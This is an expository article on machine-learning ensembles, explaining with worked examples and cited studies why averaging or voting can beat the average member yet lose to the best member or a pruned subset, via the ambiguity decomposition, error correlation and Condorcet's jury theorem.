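# When an ensemble can be worse than its best member: combining, pruning and diversity

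## What an ensemble is and what it should be compared with

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that predict the same thing from the same input, together with a rule, called the combiner, that turns their predictions into one. A weather service that averages several forecasts of tomorrow's temperature uses an ensemble, as does a clinic where five image classifiers vote on whether a mole is malignant. Engineers accept the extra computation because the combined prediction is often more accurate than a single model's. It may not be more accurate than that of the *best* single model, or of a smaller group of the same models, and people who write about ensembles have not always distinguished these comparisons.

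A model learns from training data, which are examples labelled with the correct answer. Developers normally keep back some labelled examples as validation data, which they use to choose between models. Held-out data are a further set used neither for training nor for any choice, so a score on them is a fair estimate of how the system will do on new inputs. For numerical predictions, the usual score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For predictions of a category, it is the classification error, the share of inputs for which the model picks the wrong category. Accuracy is the share for which it picks the right one.

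Bias and variance are two sources of a model's error. Training the same kind of model repeatedly on fresh samples of data produces a scatter of predictions for any given input. Variance measures how wide that scatter is, and bias measures how far its centre is from the right answer. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of a small neural network that learns a sine curve from noisy points and then predicts the sine of 2, which is about 0.909. If the predictions from many training runs scatter evenly around 0.909, their average will be close to it. If they scatter around, say, 0.95, their average will be close to 0.95, and adding more networks will reduce the variance of that average but not its bias.

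### Why train several models, and how

Dietterich, in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, gives three reasons why a single model can fall short. First, when training data are scarce, many different models fit them equally well, but the learning algorithm must output just one. A vote among the candidates lowers the risk of choosing a bad one. Second, even with plenty of data, training is a search by small improvements that can get stuck. The combined results of several searches from different starting points may be closer to the truth than any one result. Third, the true pattern may be one that no single model of the chosen kind can express. Polikar (2006) illustrates this with classifiers that can only draw a circle around one of two categories. A vote among enough of them can trace an irregular boundary that no single circle fits.

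Combining members doesn't help if they are copies of each other, so every method for building ensembles includes some way of making them differ.

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which varies the training data. One draws N times at random from N training examples, putting each example back after drawing it, so some examples appear several times in the new set and about 37% do not appear. One trains a model on this set, repeats the process perhaps 50 times, and combines the models' predictions. The gain depends on the learning method being unstable, meaning that small changes in the data produce quite different models. Decision trees, which classify an input through a chain of simple tests on its features, are unstable. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign the label of the most similar training example, are stable, and when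 Breiman bagged them on six data sets their error rates did not change.

A random forest adds a second source of variation. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on a bagged sample and chose the test at each split from a small random subset of the input features. Breiman was surprised that the forests did well even in runs where that subset contained a single feature.

Boosting builds its members one after another, whereas bagging can train them all at the same time. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, present boosting as a general way to improve the accuracy of any learning algorithm. Their version, AdaBoost, attaches a weight to each training example, trains a model, raises the weights of the examples it got wrong, and trains the next model on the reweighted data. The final prediction is a vote in which members with a lower weighted error count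 for more. Dietterich (2002) explains in *Ensemble Learning* that when many training labels are wrong, AdaBoost puts very large weights on the mislabeled examples and produces poor classifiers.

A simpler option for neural networks is to train the network several times on the same data, each time from different random initial weights, and keep all the resulting networks. Brown and colleagues ranked this as the least effective way to make networks differ, based on evidence from the small networks of the time. It has nonetheless become standard practice for large networks, under the name "deep ensembles", and *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) treats it, alongside random forests, as a leading example of an ensemble method.

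Most combiners are simple. For numbers, they take the mean. For categories, they either take a vote or average the probabilities that the members assign to each category and pick the highest. Breiman tried both methods in every classification experiment and got virtually identical error rates. More elaborate combiners learn how much weight to give each member.

### Three different comparisons

Suppose five classifiers, A to E, each predict one of two categories for the same 100 held-out inputs, and the ensemble takes a majority vote. The figures below are invented, but real models could produce them.

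| Predictor | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A | 90 |
| B | 85 |
| C | 85 |
| D | 70 |
| E | 70 |
| Average member (mean of the five scores) | 80 |
| Majority vote of all five | 85 |
| Majority vote of A, B and C | 95 |

The full ensemble scores 85, which is better than its average member (80) but worse than its best member, A (90). It also scores worse than the subset without D and E, which gets 95.

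All five classifiers fail on the same five hard inputs, so no vote among them can exceed 95. On the other inputs, no two of A, B and C fail together, so a vote of those three is always right. D and E each fail on 30 inputs, 28 of which they share. Apart from the hard five, ten of these shared failures fall on inputs where exactly one of A, B and C also fails. Three of the five votes are then wrong, so the full ensemble is wrong on these ten inputs, which A, B and C alone would get right. On the remaining inputs, A, B and C outvote D and E. A weak member therefore does harm only where its errors coincide with those of other members, and D and E often add two wrong votes at once because they share most of their errors.

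The three comparisons have a fixed order of difficulty. The average member can never be better than the best member, which can never be better than the best subset because a single member counts as a subset. An ensemble can therefore be better than the average member but worse than both the best member and the best subset, whereas an ensemble at least as good as either of those is also at least as good as the average member. The well-known 2002 result "many could be better than all" concerns the hardest comparison, the one with the best subset.

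The average member's performance is what one would get, in the long run, by picking a member at random. It is also the only one of the three yardsticks with a simple guarantee. Under squared error, an ensemble that takes the mean of its members' predictions is never worse than its average member. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that writers often wrongly cite this guarantee as the reason all ensembles work. It does not carry over to other combiners under squared error, and it does not cover comparisons with the best member.

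### Which member is the best one?

"The best member" can mean either the member that performed best on the data used for scoring or the member that one would have chosen beforehand using other data. These can be different models, and the first one's score overstates how good it is.

If ten models, each with a long-run accuracy of 80%, are scored on 100 inputs, their measured accuracies will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the models err independently, the top score will average about 86%. An ensemble with a true accuracy of 84% would typically lose to this "best member" on the test but be more accurate than any of the ten on new data. With 10,000 inputs, the top score would exceed the models' true accuracy by only about 0.6 points on average. This gap also shrinks when the models tend to fail on the same inputs, because their scores then rise and fall together.

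In practice, nobody can deploy the member that is best in hindsight, because it is known only after testing. The realistic alternative to an ensemble is a member picked on validation data, so a fair test compares the two on held-out data. The best member in hindsight is still useful as a demanding reference point, provided that whoever uses it says it was chosen in hindsight.

Brown and colleagues accept that one member may beat the ensemble, but argue that we have no criterion for identifying it in advance and so could only choose at random. This is fair for a single input, which is the case they discuss, but too strong for a whole data set, where a validation score is a criterion, though a noisy one. Validation is good at weeding out bad members but much less good at telling the top few apart. In the invented example, D would almost never rank above A on a fresh sample of 100 validation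 inputs, but B would match or beat A on roughly one such sample in eight.

Polikar notes that classifiers with similar test scores may behave differently in the field if the test data do not represent what comes later. More validation data of the same kind will not fix this. He claims only that averaging "may or may not beat" the best classifier, but reduces the risk of a particularly poor choice. On that view, an ensemble is partly insurance, and using one can be reasonable even if it is expected to do slightly worse than the best classifier would have done.

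West's *Ensemble Strategies for a Medical Diagnostic Decision Support System* used 24 classification models for the early detection of breast cancer to compare ensembles with the policy of selecting a "single best model". Ensembles drawn from a diverse collection of models were generally more accurate than the selected model, and also more accurate than bagging a single kind of model. Comparing an ensemble with a selected model is the right sort of test, though this study covers only one medical problem.

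### Where the belief in "more is better" came from

Many people came to think that adding components to an ensemble always helps, or at least never hurts. One early source of this idea is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, but in machine learning the usual starting point is *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990). *Neural Network Ensembles* used cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) to tune the design of a network, then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error.

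Dietterich credits them with a condition that later authors often repeated, that an ensemble beats all its members exactly when the members are accurate (better than random guessing) and diverse (making different errors on new inputs). The supporting calculation assumes 21 classifiers that are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote fails only if at least 11 of them are wrong, which happens about 2.6% of the time. Under the same assumptions, adding more classifiers would lower this figure further.

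Brown and colleagues call the independence assumption too strong ever to hold in practice. Without independence, the condition as worded is not enough. All five classifiers in the table above are more accurate than a coin toss, and no two make exactly the same errors, yet their vote is less accurate than A.

The belief probably stuck more because of the results than the theory. Breiman reported that bagging cut the classification error of decision trees by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set. Dietterich summarised early tests by boosting's inventors, in which boosting beat the single model on 22 benchmark problems, tied on one and did worse on four. Breiman later proved that the error of a random forest converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, and took this to explain why forests "do not overfit as more trees are added". The theorem establishes only that the error converges,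 though it is easy to infer that each extra tree is an improvement. In his earlier bagging experiments, Breiman had already found that using more than 25 models on one simulated data set was wasted effort.

How much an ensemble appears to gain depends on which single model it is compared with. The bagging study used one ordinary tree grown on the full training set. In the main results for random forests, the "one tree" column instead gives the average error of the individual trees inside the forest. The forest beats that average on all 19 data sets listed, often by a wide margin, but the average is easier to beat because the randomness used to grow the trees makes them individually less accurate. On a set of medical records used to predict diabetes, the average tree in the forest was wrong 33.1% of the time and the forest 24.2%, a gain of almost nine points. The bagging study's ordinary tree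 was wrong 25.3% of the time on the same records, so the forest's gain over it is only about one point. On a data set of glass samples, the forest's error was 20.6%, well below both the 36.9% of its average tree and the 30.4% of the ordinary one.

Neither study compared its ensembles with a carefully chosen best member or a chosen subset. For bagging and random forests, that omission probably matters little. The same random procedure produces all the trees, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to be better before testing, and the top tree on any test owes much of its lead to luck. Mattei and Garreau, who ask whether K+1 models always do better than K, consider only this case, where every member is expected in advance to perform equally well. But when an ensemble combines dissimilar models, one may really be better than the others, by a margin that can be detected on validation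 data, and the results for forests don't show that combining it with weaker ones will help.

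## Averaging predictions: when the mean loses to its best member

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that gives the squared error of a mean prediction exactly from its members' errors and how much they disagree. It guarantees that the mean's error never exceeds the members' average error. It also gives the condition for the mean to beat its best member, but that condition is not guaranteed to hold.

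### The ambiguity decomposition

Take a single input whose true value is y. The members predict f₁, f₂ and so on, and F is the mean of their predictions. The error of member i is the distance from the truth to the mean, F − y, plus the distance from the mean to the member, fᵢ − F. Squaring that sum gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (F − y)² + (fᵢ − F)² + 2(F − y)(fᵢ − F).

Now average both sides over the members. The last term disappears, because the members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

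squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − ambiguity,

where the ambiguity is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean. The identity holds on every input separately, so it also holds for averages over a data set. A version with unequal weights works in the same way, as long as the weights sum to one.

Suppose three forecasts for tomorrow's temperature are 19, 22 and 25 degrees, and the actual temperature is 20. The squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. The mean forecast is 22, the ambiguity is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, and the squared error of the mean is 10 − 6 = 4. This is much lower than the members' average squared error, but higher than the first forecast's squared error of 1.

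Ambiguity is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and the mean therefore never loses to the average member. To beat the best member, the mean has to make up the whole distance between the average member and the best one. It does so only if

ambiguity > average member error − best member's error.

Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, state this condition for a comparison with any single model and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for squared error. In the example, the gap is 10 − 1 = 9 and the ambiguity is only 6. Had the forecasts been 17, 19 and 24, the mean would have been exactly right, with an ambiguity of about 8.7 and a gap of about 7.7. The errors in this second set cancel, whereas in the first set two large errors on the warm side outweigh one small error on the cold side.

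The two sides of the condition require different data. Ambiguity can be measured on unlabeled inputs because it doesn't depend on the true value, a point Krogh and Vedelsby emphasized. But measuring the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error requires labels. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to use the mean or the best member.

Without labels, ambiguity still gives a lower limit on the members' average error, because the error of the mean can't be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples for five networks learning a square wave. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and labelled the one with the largest ambiguity. The resulting ensemble had a significantly lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples. Low ambiguity doesn't imply low error, though, because members that all make the same mistake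 have no ambiguity.

### Two members

With two members, one can find exactly how much worse the second may be before averaging stops paying off. Let member 1 be the better one. E₁ and E₂ are the members' mean squared errors, and the error moment C₁₂ is the average product of their errors. It is positive if the members tend to be wrong in the same direction and negative if they tend to be wrong in opposite directions. On each input, the error of the mean is half the sum of the two members' errors. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

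mean squared error of the mean = (E₁ + E₂ + 2C₁₂)/4.

The mean loses to member 1 when this is greater than E₁, which is to say when

E₂ + 2C₁₂ > 3E₁.

The ambiguity condition gives the same inequality. For two members, it requires the ambiguity, (E₁ + E₂ − 2C₁₂)/4, to be smaller than the gap between the average and best errors, (E₂ − E₁)/2.

Dividing C₁₂ by √(E₁E₂) gives an error correlation ρ between −1 and 1. If r = √(E₂/E₁) is the ratio of the members' typical errors, the mean loses when r² + 2ρr > 3, which is equivalent to r > √(3 + ρ²) − ρ. Squaring the right-hand side of the second inequality gives the threshold for E₂/E₁ in the last column below.

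| Error correlation ρ | Error of the mean if both members have error 1 | The mean loses to member 1 if E₂/E₁ is above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 5.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With uncorrelated errors, averaging two members can improve on the stronger one even when the weaker one has almost three times its squared error. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean becomes worse than the stronger member once the weaker member's squared error is about 1.7 times as large. At 0.8, the threshold is about 1.23 times, which means the weaker member's typical error is only 11% larger. The threshold drops because averaging removes less error when the members' errors are more correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging two equally good members reduces squared error by only a tenth, and a slightly worse second member can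 add more than that.

This error correlation includes any bias that the members share. Suppose two thermometers both read 2 degrees too high on average, and each has independent noise with a variance of 1. Each has a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, and their error moment is 4, so the error correlation is 0.8. Averaging the readings reduces the mean squared error from 5 to 4.5, not to the 2.5 that someone would expect from looking only at how the readings fluctuate.

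Perrone and Cooper (1992) gave the inequality for adding a new network to a mean of N networks in *When Networks Disagree*. The new network helps if (2N + 1) times the current mean's squared error exceeds the new network's squared error plus twice the sum of its error moments with the existing members. With N = 1 this becomes 3E₁ > E₂ + 2C₁₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the squared errors of the existing and new networks and C₁₂ is their error moment. They also noted that networks with particularly poor performance can make the mean worse, so this problem was known soon after averaging became popular.

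A recent example with language models fits the same pattern under a different score. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, averaged probability forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions about future events. On their scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made highly correlated forecasts, and mixing the two gained at most about 0.6 points over the better one. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less correlated with the others. Removing it from the best team of five forecasts lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mixtures on the same questions they used for scoring, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated, and they treat the sizes as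 only indicative.

### The floor that shared error sets

The two-member formula applies to models that have already been trained. To find out what a larger ensemble can achieve, it helps to average over the possible training runs as well. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, did this and split the expected error of a mean into bias, variance, covariance and noise. Leaving out the noise, which only adds a constant, the formula for M members is

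expected squared error of the mean = (average bias)² + (average variance)/M + (1 − 1/M) × (average covariance).

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) define each term in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*. A member's bias here is its expected prediction minus the true value. Bias can be positive or negative, so a member that tends to predict too high can cancel out one that tends to predict too low. Covariance measures how much two members' predictions move together from one training run to the next. It is positive if, for example, both members learn from the same unrepresentative examples and err in the same direction. The factors involving M arise because the square of a sum of M terms contains M products of a term with itself, which give the variances, and M(M − 1) products of different terms, which give the covariances.

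Only the variance term shrinks towards zero as M increases. Meir's *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* makes the same point about averages of linear models: the variance term falls roughly as 1/M, but the covariance term remains unless the covariances are very small. With many members, the expected error of the mean approaches the squared average bias plus the average covariance, and adding similar members cannot reduce it below that sum.

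For instance, suppose every member is unbiased, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with every other member. A single member has an expected squared error of 1. The mean of two has 0.8, the mean of five 0.68, the mean of ten 0.64 and the mean of a hundred 0.604. Averaging two members gives half of the reduction that infinitely many would give, and averaging ten gives 90% of it. These shares don't depend on the covariance, as long as the members are unbiased and have equal variances and equal pairwise covariances.

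Because of this floor, averaging more models of one kind may never match a single better model of another kind. In this example, a single model with an expected squared error of 0.5 will beat the mean of any number of the weaker models. Adding it to a hundred of them hardly helps, because it gets only about 1% of the weight in the mean.

Perrone and Cooper first derived a much more optimistic result for members whose errors are independent and average zero. With no bias or covariance, the mean of N networks has 1/N of their average squared error. They said the error could "in principle" be made arbitrarily small, then explained why it wouldn't be. When they averaged networks that recognised handwritten capital letters, performance levelled off after six or eight networks, and much of the improvement came from adding the second. They scored classification, with a heavy penalty for errors,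 so the squared-error formula doesn't strictly apply, but the curve had the shape the formula would predict.

Perrone and Cooper also gave a small example in which an ensemble has a larger expected error than a single estimate. The task is to estimate a bell curve of known width from a handful of points. The single estimate is a curve centred on the mean of all the points. To build the ensemble, they leave out each point in turn, centre a curve on the mean of the others, and average the curves. They attribute the ensemble's larger error to errors that are correlated and don't average zero. The single curve isn't a member of the ensemble, because it uses all the data and each member leaves one point out. Anyone who trains members on reduced data sets should also compare the ensemble with one model trained on all the data.

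Covariance would vanish if the members learned from independent data sets, but with a fixed amount of data, the only way to get independent sets is to divide it up, which leaves each member with less to learn from. Covariance can also be negative, which gives the mean even less variance than independent members would. Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume (2021), in *Neural Network Ensembles: Theory, Training, and the Importance of Explicit Diversity*, prove that the average correlation between N members cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1), because the variance of a sum can't be negative. The limit is −1 for two members, −0.25 for five and only −0.05 for 21. If the members have equal variances, the variance of the mean reaches zero at this limit, leaving only the bias, so a large ensemble doesn't need strongly negative correlations.

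The same arithmetic applies to portfolios of shares. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo point out that Markowitz published an equivalent decomposition in 1952, in the work that founded modern portfolio theory. Holding more shares averages out the risks specific to each company, but not the risk that the whole market falls.

### Why more disagreement is not always better

Ambiguity enters the decomposition with a minus sign, so increasing it lowers the ensemble error if the members' average error stays the same. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that members should be individually accurate and disagree "as much as possible", provided that individual errors do not increase. Their experiment shows how hard this condition is to meet. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a square wave and increased the disagreement by withholding a different subset of the examples from each network. Withholding 40 examples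 per network made the networks disagree more, but each learned from less data, and the ensemble error was the same as with none withheld. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the ensemble error and sometimes raised it.

More disagreement among members can make an ensemble worse. Suppose we add independent random noise with a variance of 1 to the predictions of each of ten members. In expectation, their average squared error rises by 1 and their ambiguity rises by 0.9, because the noise scatters them around their mean. The expected squared error of the mean therefore rises by 0.1. The ensemble is less accurate than before, even though it is much more diverse by the usual measure and beats its average member by a wider margin.

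Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo trace the problem to a quantity that appears in both parts of Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition, the average member error and the ambiguity. This quantity is the members' average variance plus the spread of their expected predictions around the ensemble's expected prediction. Increasing it raises both parts by the same amount, so the changes cancel. Greater disagreement lowers the ensemble's error only if it comes with lower covariance between members, or with biases that offset each other better, and if this outweighs any increase in the other terms.

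The best members for an ensemble may be less accurate individually than the model one would choose to use alone. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple model of an ensemble of linear learners exactly. They found that large ensembles benefit from members that overfit, meaning that they follow accidental features of their training data too closely. Ueda and Nakano's formula suggests a reason. Overfitting models tend to have low bias and high variance, and averaging reduces only the variance.

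Wood and colleagues bring these results together and extend them beyond squared error. A loss is a rule for scoring how bad a prediction is. For a broad family of losses, they prove that, apart from noise,

expected loss of the ensemble = average bias + average variance − diversity.

Diversity here is the expected ambiguity, measured with the chosen loss. The bias term differs from Ueda and Nakano's because Wood and colleagues compute each member's bias as a loss before averaging. Suppose one thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high and another always reads 2 degrees too low. Under Ueda and Nakano's formula, the average bias is zero, and so is the expected error. In the newer version, the average bias is 4 and the diversity, which is subtracted, is also 4, so the expected error is again zero. Both formulas are correct, but the cancellation of opposite biases appears in the bias term of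 the first and the diversity term of the second.

The decomposition works only if the combiner matches the loss. The matching combiner is the prediction with the lowest average loss when scored against the members' own predictions. For squared error, this is the ordinary mean. Many classifiers output a probability for each category and are trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. The matching combiner for that loss is a normalised geometric mean, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each category, takes the Mth root, and rescales the results to sum to one. For Poisson loss, a common choice for predicting counts, it is the geometric mean without rescaling.

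If two classifiers give category A probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97, their ordinary mean is 0.835 and their normalised geometric mean is about 0.897. The geometric mean's cross-entropy is 0.085 lower than the members' average, whether or not A is correct. The ordinary mean's is 0.013 lower if A is correct and 0.553 lower if it isn't. Wood and colleagues prove that the ordinary mean of probabilities also never has a higher cross-entropy than the average member. But the size of its advantage depends on the right answer, so it can't be calculated from the members' disagreement alone. Their theorem identifies which combiner makes the decomposition exact, and they don't claim that this combiner predicts better. Aitchison and colleagues took ordinary means of their language models' forecasts and scored them with a logarithmic rule, so the exact decomposition doesn't apply to their results.

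In an experiment on California house prices, Wood and colleagues measured the three terms for bagged decision trees. As they added trees of a fixed depth, average bias and average variance stayed constant and diversity grew, so the whole improvement came from diversity. When they fixed the number of trees at ten and varied the depth, all three terms changed. Their results for ensembles of 30 trees show that error can be lower even when the individual trees have a larger variance. Bagged trees with a maximum depth of eight had a mean squared error of 0.35, against 0.47 for a single tree of that depth. Bagged trees of unlimited depth, which vary more, had an error of 0.30, and a random forest, whose trees vary still more, had an error of 0.28.

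Neural networks that classified handwritten digits gave the opposite result. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were considerably more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100 hidden units, but they performed worse. The larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their lower diversity didn't matter.

Wood and colleagues also prove that when all members are of a single kind, diversity can't exceed the average variance. At best, diversity cancels the variance and leaves the average bias, so increasing diversity further requires members with more variance. They therefore describe diversity as part of a three-way trade-off with bias and variance, and advise against maximising it. Ensembles that mix different kinds of model can do slightly better, because their biases can also partly cancel.

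In the house-price experiment, the large ensembles came close to this limit. For trees of unlimited depth, the average bias was about 0.28, so further averaging could remove almost none of the ensemble's error of 0.30. Wood and colleagues estimated bias by retraining on random 90% portions of one data set and comparing the results with the observed prices, so their figure includes any noise in those prices and much of the error that comes from having that particular data set. It is still a good guide to how much adding trees would help, but a poor guide to the benefit of more data.

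### Why the additive form fails for classification error

Wood and colleagues prove that the formula fails for classification error, whichever combiner is used. Suppose 60% of the members choose category 1, the other 40% choose category 2, and the ensemble follows the majority. If category 1 is correct, the average member error is 0.4 and the ensemble's error is 0, an improvement of 0.4. If category 2 is correct, the average member error is 0.6 and the ensemble's error is 1, which is worse by 0.4. If the ensemble follows the minority instead, its error is 0.6 worse than the average when category 1 is correct and 0.6 better when category 2 is correct. The members disagree to the same extent whichever category is correct. A quantity that depends only on the predictions can't equal both 0.4 and −0.4, so no measure of disagreement can take the place that ambiguity has under squared error.

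A mean avoids this because it can fall between its members' predictions, whereas a vote has to choose one category, and the members that chose another contribute nothing to the answer. In the temperature example, if the true value changes, the average member error and the error of the mean change by the same amount, so the ambiguity stays at 6.

For classification error, Wood and colleagues define a "diversity-effect" as the average member error minus the ensemble's error. By definition, then, the ensemble's error always equals the average member error minus the diversity-effect. The diversity-effect can be negative, and it is useful for describing where an ensemble's gains came from, but calculating it requires already knowing the ensemble's error.

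Ortega and colleagues still prove an inequality: the error of a majority vote is at most four times the difference between the average member error and a measure of diversity. Their measure depends on how evenly the members split between right and wrong on each input, so it too requires labels. The factor of four makes the guarantee weak. If the members are wrong 20% of the time on average, the inequality can establish that the vote beats the best member only if that member's error is above 16%, even when the errors are spread over the inputs as favourably as possible. A vote may well beat a member with a lower error, but whether it does depends on which members are wrong together.

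## Majority voting: how accurate the members must be

Condorcet's jury theorem is the oldest well-known result about the accuracy of a majority vote. Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785 with juries in mind. The theorem assumes that members err independently, so it does not account for members that tend to be wrong together.

Condorcet's jury theorem makes three assumptions. The vote is between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of choosing the correct option. The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1.

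A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or if exactly two are, so its accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and with five voters the accuracy rises to 0.837. At p = 0.4, three voters reach only 0.352, which is worse than one of them alone. When p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

| Accuracy of each independent voter | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
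|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Equal accuracy is the easiest assumption to relax. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, note that a version of the theorem still holds if the voters' mean accuracy is above 1/2. Independence is much harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still be wrong together because they have seen the same evidence or learned to interpret it the same way. Classifiers trained on the same examples have this problem too, and a blurred photograph is likely to mislead many of them at once.

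One remedy is to assume that votes are independent only when the circumstances, such as the available evidence, are held fixed. But the voters must then be right more often than wrong in *every* set of circumstances, including those where the evidence is misleading. Holding more fixed makes independence more plausible but the accuracy condition less so, which the encyclopedia calls a fundamental tension.

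Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, shows how much damage this can do even if the only circumstance held fixed is the true category. Suppose half the patients are sick, and each classifier detects 90% of the sick but also raises a false alarm for 60% of the healthy. Each classifier is then right 65% of the time, well above 1/2. If the classifiers err independently within each group, a vote of three is right for 97.2% of the sick and 35.2% of the healthy, or 66.2% overall, which is slightly better than a single classifier. But a very large vote would declare everyone sick and be right only half the time.

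For two equally common categories, Zhu concludes that a large vote is beneficial only if the members on average detect at least half of the positive cases and raise false alarms on at most half of the negative ones. Zhu excludes members that are worse than guessing, because a vote that puts every case in one category can beat them and still be useless. The proof also requires the total correlation between members to stay limited. In a rough calculation that Zhu labels speculative, with a correlation of 0.7 between all members, meeting the detection and false-alarm conditions no longer guaranteed a gain. The largest possible gain over the average member was just over four percentage points.

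Zhu blames part of the confusion on a misreading of boosting. Schapire proved in 1990 that boosting can turn a method only slightly better than guessing into an arbitrarily accurate one, but his proof depends on training the classifiers in sequence. It doesn't imply that a simple vote among weak classifiers would do the same.

### More than two categories

With more than two categories, an ensemble usually follows a plurality rule and picks the category with the most votes, even without a majority. Members then don't need to be right more than half the time. List and Goodin prove that if independent voters are more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as voters are added. With k options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, any accuracy above 1/k is enough. For classifiers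 of handwritten digits, which have ten options, that means accuracy above 10%.

Convergence can be slow. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.3 and the four wrong ones with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct option wins outright 36% of the time with 11 voters, 65% with 51 and 98% with 301. A machine-learning ensemble with five or ten members would gain little from voting under these conditions.

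The figure of 1/k is also too optimistic for most classifiers, because their errors are not spread evenly. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, observe that models may mistake a photo of a dog for another animal but are unlikely to call it a car. A large vote is reliable only if members choose the correct answer more often than the most popular wrong one. If they choose "dog" with probability 0.40 and "wolf" with probability 0.45, the vote will almost always be "wolf", regardless of the number of other categories. When nearly all the errors go to one rival category, the threshold is close to 1/2 again.

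### When the vote loses to its strongest member

Even with two options and fully independent errors, passing 1/2 doesn't protect a vote from losing to its best member. Consider three voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, where these are true long-run accuracies and not scores on a particular test. The majority is right in three kinds of case:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- the strongest and exactly one other are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
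- only the two weaker voters are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The majority vote's accuracy is 0.792, which is better than the voters' average of 0.7 but far below the best voter's 0.9. Adding two more independent voters with accuracy 0.6 lowers it slightly, to 0.786.

To find out when a vote of three does better than its strongest voter, one only has to look at the cases where they give different answers. That happens when both of the other voters disagree with the strongest. Call the accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, with p₁ the highest. The vote gains when the strongest voter is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability (1 − p₁)p₂p₃. It loses when the strongest is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). The vote is therefore more accurate than the strongest voter only if

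[p₂/(1 − p₂)] × [p₃/(1 − p₃)] > p₁/(1 − p₁).

Each of these fractions is a voter's odds of being right, so the product of the two weaker voters' odds must exceed the odds of the strongest. If the strongest has an accuracy of 0.9, its odds are 9, and two equally accurate partners each need odds above 3, or an accuracy above 0.75. In the example, their odds are 1.5 each, and the product is only 2.25. If the partners differ, the more accurate one can make up for the other. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 give odds of 4 and about 2.33, with a product of about 9.33, so the three-way vote is slightly more accurate than the strongest voter, at 0.902.

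| Accuracy of the strongest voter | Accuracy that two equal partners must exceed | Partners' error at that point, relative to the strongest voter's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.1 times |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 3.7 times |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9.1 times |

The last column shows that a very accurate voter can be combined with partners that have several times its error without making the vote less accurate than that voter alone. This depends heavily on the voters' errors being independent, in which case two partners that are each wrong 9% of the time are both wrong on less than 1% of inputs.

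The same comparison of odds gives the best possible rule for voters with known accuracies and independent errors. According to Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, that rule sides with the group of voters with the larger product of odds, which amounts to weighting each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds. For three voters who are all better than chance, the best rule is to follow the strongest voter alone if that voter's odds exceed the product of the other two voters' odds, and to use a simple majority otherwise.

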